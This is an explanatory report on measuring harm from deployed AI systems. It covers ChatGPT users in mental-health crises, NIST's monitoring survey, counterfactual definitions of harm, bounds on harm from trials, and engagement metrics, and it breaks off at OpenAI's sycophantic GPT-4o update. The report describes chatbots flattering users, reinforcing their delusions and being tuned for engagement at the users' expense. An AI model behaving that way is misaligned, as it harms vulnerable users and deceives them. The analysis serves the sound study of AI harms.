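# Detecting when a deployed AI system is harming people

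## What harm is and why it is hard to detect

A deployed AI system is one that people use outside its developer's tests, such as a chatbot, a driverless car, or a program that helps a bank decide who gets a loan. Detecting harm from such a system means finding out whether some people are worse off because of it, how many, and by how much. Developers usually test a system before release, but tests cover only the situations their designers thought of, and users will use it in others. Some evidence of harm therefore appears only once the system is in use, and someone has to collect it.

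A company with hundreds of millions of users can have difficulty knowing when its system is hurting some of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of OpenAI, which develops the chatbot ChatGPT, to reconstruct how the company faced this problem in 2025. In March of that year, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other company leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were one of the first signs of harm. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The two journalists found nearly 50 cases of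 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died.

A study by OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which came out the same month as the emails, gave another warning. It found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The safety researchers considered nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that the idea was set aside for months. There was reason for doubt, since heavy use and bad outcomes can go together for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. But neither the emails nor the study gave OpenAI a way to work out how many people were in trouble or whether ChatGPT had caused it.

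### Hazards, incidents and harms

A harm is an outcome that leaves a person worse off than they would have been under a stated baseline. The baseline could be no AI, an earlier version of the system, or a human doing the same task. Whether an outcome counts as harm can depend on which baseline is used. Someone who follows a chatbot's mediocre medical advice may be worse off than if they had seen a doctor but better off than if they had asked nobody. Formal definitions of harm disagree about hard cases, but this simple definition is enough to distinguish harm from related terms.

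A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. An incident is an event in which, by someone's report, an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. For example, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes is a hazard. A newspaper story about a man who stopped sleeping after weeks of such agreement describes an incident. The harm, if there was one, is the difference between how his life went and how it would have gone otherwise, which a reporter cannot observe directly. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes a narrower definition of "AI incident" that covers only events that lead to actual harm, and it classes events that could plausibly have led to harm as "AI hazards". A near miss therefore counts as an incident in some collections and not in others, which affects any total.

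Most measurement assesses hazards rather than the harm people experience. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) gathered 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers. One of these is a score for how often a language model completes a sentence with offensive words. A bad score shows that the model produces such words, but not whether anyone read them and was harmed. The team found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its output, to a harm that users later experienced. Only about 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The team finished collecting papers in early 2024, so the review leaves out most research on today's chatbots.

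People often ignore terrible answers, so a harmful output may not harm anyone. A person can also be harmed when no single output is harmful. For example, someone may slowly withdraw from their friends while receiving a long series of answers that are each unobjectionable.

### From cases to causes

Whether 50 cases is a lot depends on exposure, meaning how much people use a system or are subject to it, counted in users, hours, miles or decisions. Exposure is the denominator of any harm rate. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the journalists wrote, so 50 cases would be one per 16 million users if there were no others, though nobody believes that. The number of users has since passed 1 billion a week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The exposure relevant to a particular harm is often known much less precisely. Estimates of the share of people who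 use chatbots for their mental health run from roughly 25% to 50%, and there are hardly any estimates for psychiatric patients, as *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) points out.

After releasing a new model in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. This figure is a prevalence, the share of people who have a condition. It does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some of those people would have been just as ill without it.

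The measured prevalence of a harm also depends on the detector. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.07%, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among a million users there are 700 real cases, of which it flags 630. It also flags 1% of the remaining 999,300 users, which makes 9,993 false alarms, so only about one flag in seventeen is correct. Even a detector with a specificity of 99.93% would report a prevalence of 0.07% in a population with no cases. For rare conditions, the accuracy of the measurement depends mostly on specificity, because even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

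Confounding, a mixing of causes, also makes harm hard to detect. If lonely people turn to chatbots more than others do, chatbot users will be lonelier on average even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Huang and colleagues that followed 3,843 adolescents across two points in time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. A one-off survey of the same teenagers could have shown only that dependence was associated with anxiety and depression, and many readers would have blamed the chatbot.

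Random assignment is the standard remedy for confounding. If chance decides who gets the system, the two groups will have similar shares of lonely and sociable people, and of people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. A later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance then comes from the system. But this only works for whatever was randomly assigned. OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and the features the experimenters varied, such as voice, made no significant difference. The worrying result concerned people who chose to use ChatGPT more, so it was as open to confounding as a survey result. Even an experiment that randomizes the right thing yields an average effect, the mean difference between people with and without the system, which can be zero while some people gain and others lose.

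### Why harm escapes notice

Some harms are so rare that testing before release will almost always miss them. If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users, a trial of a thousand people has about a 1% chance of seeing even one case, but among a billion users it affects 10,000.

Some harms appear late. A teenager who has a chatbot handle every awkward conversation may not realize what they failed to learn until years later, after the developer has replaced the model several times. Diel and colleagues found no research on the long-term effects of relying on chatbots for thinking, although short-term experiments exist.

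A third difficulty is that many of the harms people worry about are already common. Human drivers kill people every day, so one death caused by a driverless car doesn't show whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose that 5% of people would be depressed in a given year anyway, and that a chatbot raises this to 5.1%. Among a billion users, that is a million additional depressed people, who look no different from the 50 million who would have been depressed without it. An experiment would need around 750,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

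Finally, much harm happens where the system keeps no record. Adam Raine, a California teenager, talked with ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before he took his life in April 2025. The conversations passed through OpenAI's systems, but his death happened outside them, and his parents sued in August. Developers may never learn of less extreme outcomes, such as a lost job or a marriage that grows distant. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may not even have a central log of conversations.

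A developer is therefore more likely to notice a strange harm than a common one. The March 2025 emails stood out because they were bizarre, whereas a slight rise in ordinary unhappiness would have given nobody a reason to write in.

### The state of monitoring

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its survey of the problem, NIST AI 800-4. For it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops that they held in April and May 2025, one with federal experts, one with outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees from a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. Six categories of monitoring came out of this:

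- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent?)
- human factors (how do people and the system interact, and are the outputs good and transparent?)
- security (can attackers exploit or misuse it?)
- compliance (does it meet laws and standards?)
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?)

Harm to users falls mostly under human factors and large-scale impacts, both of which are underdeveloped areas. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. On large-scale impacts, participants were still asking how to define an impact. Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even shared terminology are "nascent". Where the law requires monitoring, there is not yet an agreed way to do it.

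Some obstacles are more human than technical. Participants complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. One said that pop-up surveys get answers only from unhappy people. Others raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The survey has a similar limitation, because Rao and colleagues kept the job manageable by covering only the system and the components it directly interacts with, leaving out societal indicators. That limit is reasonable for a standards body, but it excludes most of the harms that leave no trace in the logs.

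*Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, one of a set of questions from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), argues that purely technical evaluation cannot measure how much harm has increased since before an AI system arrived, or attribute that increase correctly. It calls for a scientific method for establishing the baseline and the intended outcome before deployment, then a check for any increase in harm afterwards, with benefits and drawbacks broken down by sub-population. It suggests using existing instruments such as the World Values Survey for the social part of the baseline. The dangers it lists include "creeping harms", such as a gradual increase in loneliness or loss of autonomy.

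Life before a technology is the right baseline for judging whether it has been good for people, but it is hard to use. Somebody has to have measured the right things beforehand, and for chatbots it is too late to do so. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the record of life before it consists of whatever earlier surveys happened to ask. A plain before-and-after comparison also attributes to the AI the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. A team deciding whether to ship an update needs a different baseline, which is the version already running.

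Researchers have measured little about harm from AI systems, even in mental health, which has had more attention than most areas. For a review published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, Diel and colleagues searched five databases in the autumn of 2025, screened more than 3,000 articles and kept 119: 32 conceptual pieces, 29 studies of chatbots as mental health support, 15 on overreliance in thinking, 36 on emotional dependence and 7 on "AI psychosis", the proposed link between chatbot use and delusions. Of the 29 support studies, 18 gave a chatbot scripted messages from imaginary patients and graded its replies. Such studies show that chatbots can respond badly to someone in crisis, but they don't measure how often real users get such replies or what happens to them next. The only survey among the 29 suggests that regular users seldom encounter harmful content.

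The rest of the evidence is uneven. Six of the seven psychosis papers are conceptual, and the seventh again uses scripted prompts. Research on dependence has plenty of data, but 19 of its 36 papers report correlations at a single point in time, often using questionnaires adapted from research on smartphone or internet addiction and not clinically validated for chatbots. One of the studies classed 76% of its 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent, but this may be due more to the questionnaire than to the users. The best-supported harm, and the least dramatic, is a drop in performance after people delegate thinking tasks to a chatbot, for which there are three experiments. Diel and colleagues conclude that it is unknown how often most of the other harms occur or how they affect users. The review left out papers on benefits and did not grade the quality of the papers it included,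 so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* summarises a January 2026 panel on which John Torous, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the review, made the point more bluntly. He said that researchers have neither a list of the harms nor methods for measuring them, and that many study suicide while less severe harms go uncounted. Data are also lacking well outside psychiatry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

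Several kinds of evidence could fill parts of the gap. Case reports, patient records and chat logs donated by users give detail about individuals. Incident databases and crash statistics supply counts, and sometimes rates. Classifiers run over real conversations can cover millions of users, though false positives limit their usefulness. Audits compare a system's decisions with what later happened to the people affected. Surveys, follow-up studies and natural experiments capture outcomes that the logs miss, and randomised experiments control for confounding. Tests with simulated users can examine a system before real people use it.

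## Formal definitions of harm and the limits of data

The definition of harm given above is a version of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, if nobody had performed it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the action, so even unlimited data may not be enough to determine how many people a system has harmed. The account also gives odd results in some cases, and someone has to choose the baseline for the comparison.

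### A measure of counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a quantity that a program could calculate. They start from a causal model of how actions lead to outcomes, and a utility function that scores how good each outcome is for the person affected. They also need a default action, which serves as the baseline. Given what an agent did and how it turned out, the model yields the probability of each outcome the person would have had under the default. If that alternative is better than what actually happened, the shortfall counts as harm. If it is no better, the harm is zero. Averaging over everything that might happen gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it:

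expected harm = E[max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(outcome under the action))]

Here E means the average and U the utility. Expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default, so an average effect gives only the net of benefit and harm, without the size of either.

The main example from Richens and colleagues compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive here too. If the default is no treatment, the mild treatment harms nobody, because anyone who dies after it would have died without it. Half of the 20% killed by the drastic treatment would have recovered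 on their own, so its expected harm is 10%. Survival is still equal because the drastic treatment saves 40% of patients and the mild one saves 30%. Doctors systematically favour the mild treatment, according to Richens and colleagues, but a program that maximised survival would have no preference.

Penalising deaths after the drastic treatment more heavily in the program's score would fix the problem only until the treatments change. Suppose the two drugs swapped mechanisms while both kept their 80% survival rate. The outcome statistics would stay the same, so retraining would change nothing, and the program would go on choosing what is now the harmful drug. Richens and colleagues proved a general version of this. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the action, the context and the outcome that occurs, as standard machine learning objectives do. For any factual objective,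 some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as much good on average with less harm. The proof assumes only that the person cares to some degree about outcomes and that at least two alternatives to the default action exist.

The theorem proves that such a change exists but does not show how often one would occur in practice. As a remedy, Richens and colleagues subtract expected harm, multiplied by a chosen degree of harm aversion, from the utility that the program maximises. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the treatment's effect by only 2%. But calculating expected harm requires the causal model, which outcome data alone cannot supply. A safeguard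 that used this definition to block actions likely to harm would also need the causal model.

### Pre-emption and failure to benefit

The simple account has trouble when a second threat would have caused the same harm if the first had not. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) borrows an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so on the simple account the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption. In a more realistic case, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, and the refugees would have died either way.

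Chatbots raise the same problem. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions, its developer can reply that the user would have found them with a search engine. Under the simple account, that reply is a complete defence whenever it is true.

The account also treats every failure to help as a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him.

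Beckers and colleagues deal with these cases by adding two things. One is a default utility, a level of welfare below which an outcome can count as harm. The other is a more careful notion of cause. An action harms a person, on their definition, if:

- the person ends up below the default utility, and
- the action, rather than some alternative action, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

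The causal test is contrastive, meaning that it compares one action and outcome with another action and outcome. It also lets the analyst hold some facts fixed at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The analyst can likewise hold fixed the fact that the search engine did not supply the instructions. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default utility is that of having none, and he does not fall below it. If Batman had bought him a set every season for years, the default might be different.

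Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts differently. They choose a default action to suit the question, and in cases of pre-emption they count only the harm an action causes through certain causal paths, excluding its effect on what other people do. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to choose the paths can tailor the result.

Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and a sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that this second sniper did not fire, the officer's choice counts as a cause of the death, and so as a harm, even though no choice open to the officer would have saved the soldier. Neither definition seems to get every case right. Under both, whether a choice counts as a harm depends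 on a default that the modeller has to supply.

### Who sets the default

The choice of default can greatly change how much harm is counted. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, returns to the mild and drastic treatments. It takes being cured as the default, since effective treatments exist, and compares each treatment with all the alternatives. The drastic treatment then harms the 20% of patients it kills. The mild treatment harms 16%, because it fails to save 20% and the drastic one would have cured four fifths of those. The mild and drastic treatments thus harm 0% and 10% of patients under one default, and 16% and 20% under the other.

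Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment" as the default for comparison, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that medicine usually measures a drug's harms against a placebo, and that comparing each patient's outcome with the best possible treatment for that patient would count a drug as harmful merely for being less effective. Both points seem right. A regulator deciding whether to allow a chatbot at all has reason to compare it with no chatbot, whereas someone judging a developer who ignored a cheap safety fix would compare the chatbot with the fixed version.

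People with different interests will pick different defaults. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. It is designed to allow its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so it does not alert him and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob far more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. They disagree about which alternatives to compare, and the manufacturer settled that question for its own purposes when it designed the car. In another case, a system that reads brain scans better than humans on average misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human reading of the same scan, while the hospital compares it with the results of its best overall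 policy.

When a chatbot talks with a suicidal user, the default against which harm is measured could be silence, the previous model, a crisis line or a good therapist. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as a strength. Custom partly determines it. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States but probably not in Europe. Chatbots have no settled custom yet. Until they do, a harm rate published without its default is hard to interpret, and a developer free to choose the default can choose one that makes its system look less harmful.

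Comparing each update with the version already running can lead in a circle, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show with an example from medicine. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
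| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. Yet giving no treatment does better than giving weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. Similarly, a developer who compared each version only with the last could approve two updates that each help at least as many users as they hurt, and end up with a product that is worse for most users than the original.

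The circle arises because counting how many people do better or worse ignores how much each person gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three options average 3.5 and none is harmful. A trial can estimate harm defined this way, which is a large practical advantage. But the definition treats the mild and drastic treatments as equally harmless, which is the result that Richens and colleagues set out to avoid. Medical statisticians have had the same argument, and as Beckers and colleagues describe it, they disagree about how much more a death that the treatment causes should count than a death that it prevents. A decision-maker who counts the two equally needs only the average effect, but one who gives more weight to the deaths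 it causes has to know how many people the treatment harms.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Even a flawless randomised trial does not usually show how many people a treatment harmed. Kowalski (2019), in *A Model of a Randomized Experiment*, uses a trial of a drug for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to explain why. Any such trial contains four types of patient: those who would live with or without the drug, those it would save, those it would kill, and those who would die regardless. Among 1,690 patients, the death rate was 31% without the drug and 6 percentage points lower with it. The article reporting the trial said that the drug would save one additional life for every 16 patients. Kowalski notes that it would be more accurate to say one life on net, since the drug also increased serious bleeding and might have killed some patients while saving more.

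The possible range follows from simple arithmetic. Let Y0 be a person's outcome without a system and Y1 the outcome with it, where 1 means well and 0 means unwell. The system harms the people for whom Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0, and their share of the population is the fraction harmed. A trial shows the distribution of Y1 in one group and of Y0 in another. It does not show which outcome with treatment belongs to the same person as which outcome without it, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) puts the problem. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the limits on what the trial can establish:

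max(0, P(Y0=1) − P(Y1=1)) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(P(Y0=1), P(Y1=0))

The lower limit is the net fall in the share of people who are well, or zero if there is no fall, because at least that share must have gone from well to unwell. The upper limit holds because the system can harm only people who would have been well without it, and everyone it harms is unwell with it. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same totals could narrow them. In the sepsis trial, 69% of patients survived without the drug and 25% died with it, so it killed between 0% and 25% of patients and saved between 6% and 31%. Kowalski estimated that it killed two patients for every three it saved, but the totals are equally compatible with it killing nobody, and her figure depends on her own estimator, from a paper she later replaced.

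Now suppose that 90% of people are well without a chatbot and 90% are well with it. The average effect is zero, but the fraction harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The chatbot may have changed nobody's outcome, or it may have made a tenth of its users unwell and kept another tenth from being unwell. Among 100 million users, it could have harmed anywhere from none to 10 million. Kallus concludes that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'" The upper limit is lower when bad outcomes are rare. If only 1% of a system's users are unwell, it cannot have made more than 1% of them unwell.

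Data from people who chose for themselves whether to use the system are much weaker. Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023), in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, derived the limits that such data place on the fraction harmed when unmeasured confounding is possible. When the outcome is either well or unwell, the lower limit is always zero. The upper limit is the share of people who are either unwell users or well non-users. If half the population uses the chatbot and 90% of each half is well, the fraction harmed could be anything from 0% to 50%. A survey of any size therefore cannot prove that a system harmed anyone unless the analyst adds an assumption about confounding.

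Assumptions can narrow the range of possible harm rates. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a human expert a short list of possible answers and require a choice from it. The system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the list. If shortening a list never makes an expert miss a correct answer that is still on it, the harm rate is the share of cases in which the expert was right alone and the list left out the correct answer. Researchers can estimate that share before the system is deployed. But no experiment can check the assumption, because it compares the choices the same expert would make from two different lists on the same case. A weaker version, which concerns only average success rates, can be tested but gives only a range for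 the harm rate. Data from two studies with human participants showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so the system that makes experts most accurate may not be the one that does harm least often.

### Why it matters who is vulnerable

Researchers can prove more from a trial if they record relevant facts about participants before it starts. In the earlier example of the chatbot with an average effect of zero, suppose half the participants live alone.

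| Group | Well without the chatbot | Well with it | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live with others | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Live alone | 82% | 80% | 2% to 20% |
| Everyone, ignoring living situation | 90% | 90% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone, combining the two groups | 90% | 90% | 1% to 10% |

No one who lives with others is unwell when using the chatbot, so it harmed none of them. Among people who live alone, the share who are well is 2 points lower with the chatbot, so it harmed at least 2% of them, and at least 1% of everyone. The trial now proves harm, even though the average effect is still exactly zero. In the combined totals, the gain among people who live with others had offset the loss among those who live alone.

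The general method is to calculate the bounds separately for each kind of person and then average them. The better the recorded traits predict outcomes, the narrower the range. In a simulation by Kallus, the range narrowed from 0–50% to a single value of 25% as the traits became more predictive. Kallus also applied the method to a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Moving people from private to public job counselling slightly raised the average rate of re-employment within six months, so a policymaker might well have made the switch. But when Kallus took personal traits into account, the lower limit on the fraction harmed rose from zero to above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch would have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found.

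A developer that records nothing about its users' circumstances can therefore run an excellent experiment and miss a harm that it could have proved with that information. For a chatbot, age, past mental illness and isolation are plausible traits to record, but they are sensitive, and many users would rather not disclose them. Researchers have to measure these traits before people start using the system, because the system may change them. Each group must also be large. Among people who live alone, a trial needs about 6,000 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82% to 80% at the usual significance threshold. A team that compares enough groups will find one that did worse by chance.

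Kallus points out that the bounds describe the population in the study. A trial that excludes people with a history of psychosis therefore cannot establish anything about harm to them without outside evidence.

The split also shows that, in the example, all of the proven harm falls on people who were already less likely to be well. Beckers and colleagues argue that it matters who is harmed as well as how much harm there is in total, since most people would object more to a policy that harms 1,000 members of one poor minority than to one that harms 1,000 people at random. They suggest adding a penalty when the average harm to a group identified in advance exceeds the population's average by some margin. The sizes of the penalty and the margin are ethical choices that the data do not determine.

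### Whether a system harmed a particular person

The split trial shows that the chatbot makes some people who live alone unwell. Lawyers and epidemiologists call this general causation. Suppose Maria lives alone, used the chatbot and became unwell. Whether the chatbot harmed her is a question of individual causation, which the trial can answer only imprecisely.

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies the probability of necessity, which is the quantity needed in such a case. For a smoker with cancer, it is the probability that the person would not have had cancer without smoking. With randomised data, its lower limit is the excess risk divided by the risk among exposed people. The risk of being unwell for people who live alone is 20% with the chatbot and 18% without it, so the lower limit is 2/20, or 10%. The upper limit is 100%, because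 the trial does not rule out that the chatbot harmed every user who lives alone and is now unwell, while preventing almost as many others from being unwell.

Where Maria falls in that range depends on assumptions. If the chatbot never helps anyone who lives alone, the figure is exactly 10%. If people who live alone are alike in every relevant way and pure chance decides who becomes unwell, the figure is 82%, the share who are well without the chatbot, according to the formula Watson and Beckers give for models without hidden causes. Both assumptions fit the trial data perfectly. Watson and Beckers show that the limits of the range stay the same even if outcomes are partly random and there is no fact about what would have happened to Maria, as long as the analyst adds no further assumptions.

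The lower limit is informative when a system multiplies a risk. If an outcome affects 1 person in a million without a system and 10 in a million with it, at least 90% of the cases among users would not have happened without it. If the risk doubles, the limit is 50%. The limit is only about 2% for the chatbot imagined earlier, which raises the rate of depression from 5% to 5.1%, so hardly any of the people it made depressed could show from the statistics alone that it caused their depression.

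Evidence about an individual can narrow the trial's range, and sometimes it is enough to determine whether the system harmed that person without any trial. If a driverless car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, its recordings may leave little doubt that it harmed the cyclist, even if the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would. Chat logs are seldom as clear, because a conversation is one influence among many and no log records what would have happened to the user without it.

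## Why satisfaction and engagement can hide harm

Companies record how users react to a system and rely on those reactions when choosing which version to release. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI also looks at which of two answers they prefer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

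A Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes how the company trained the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. Meta tried several signals from users and kept two for selecting training examples: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and whether they gave a thumbs-up. It then ran a week-long A/B test of each new version, comparing users randomly given that version with users given the current one. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" measured how much they used them, excluding people who didn't use them at all. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch did better than the version they were compared with, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

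An A/B test is a randomised experiment, so it deals with confounding. But it measures the effect only on what the company records, and a week-long test is too short for slow harms to appear. A company that treats a rise in engagement as good for users is assuming that what people choose is good for them, which economists call revealed preference. This is often reasonable, since someone who returns to a chatbot every week for help with spreadsheets probably finds it useful. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and points out that less time in the product often means it worked. OpenAI still counts daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign of usefulness, although people also return daily to things they wish they could stop using.

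### A model with two selves

A company that wants to make its users happy can fail if it only watches what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

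In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. For a user who visits the platform, this gives:

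expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wanted. The second covers the part when only impulse keeps the user there, and each item is a pure loss of W. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected utility is negative. The platform can see how many items people view but not how much utility they get. With W = 1, the formulas give results like these:

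| Content | p | q | v | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 | 3 |

The platform can lengthen a session from five items to eight by making the content interesting for longer, which raises the user's utility from 5 to 8, or by making it more moreish, which cuts utility to 2. It cannot distinguish these changes by session length. If it kept increasing moreishness, utility would fall to zero when sessions averaged ten items, and any further increase would make the user quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users.

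They prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it either is more moreish or holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The padded content in the table is of the second kind, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spread an answer over ten messages would look engaging for the same reason.

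Engagement is a good proxy for user utility when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.05 and every option has a value of 2. The user then loses at most about 0.1 units of utility when the system chooses the most engaging option. If values can differ from 2 by up to 0.1, and the best option has sessions of five items, the maximum loss rises to about 1.1, because small differences in value add up over a long session.

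The model favors platforms by assuming that the reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will be like. Under this assumption, users never do worse on average than they would by staying away, so they are harmed only in comparison with a better version of the platform. But someone who thinks a chatbot is revealing the secrets of the universe to them is not predicting well, and could keep returning even if it leaves them worse off than having no chatbot. The model also treats items as independent of one another, which fits a feed better than a conversation.

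### When random choice would be better

Content creators also respond to what a platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality or into tricks such as clickbait. Both increase engagement, but tricks take less effort and make the content worse for users. In the model, the platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would still be willing to consume.

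Immorlica and colleagues prove that users can end up worse off when a platform recommends items by engagement than when it recommends them at random. For example, when tricks take no effort, creators competing on engagement add them until their content is barely worth the user's time, which leaves users no better off than if they had skipped it. Under random recommendation, creators gain no views from tricks or extra quality, so they make as little effort as they can. Users then get plain content that is slightly better than nothing.

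The proof requires that all users tolerate tricks equally and that zero-effort content has some positive value. If such content has no value, users gain nothing under either method. If two kinds of user differ in tolerance, either method can be better. The model also gives companies a selfish reason for caution. When users differ enough, a platform that rewarded quality could get more engagement than one that rewarded engagement, though quality is hard to observe.

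A chatbot has no outside creators, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But training can create similar pressure if it generates many candidate answers and reinforces the ones users like best.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days, although it had done well on the company's metrics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

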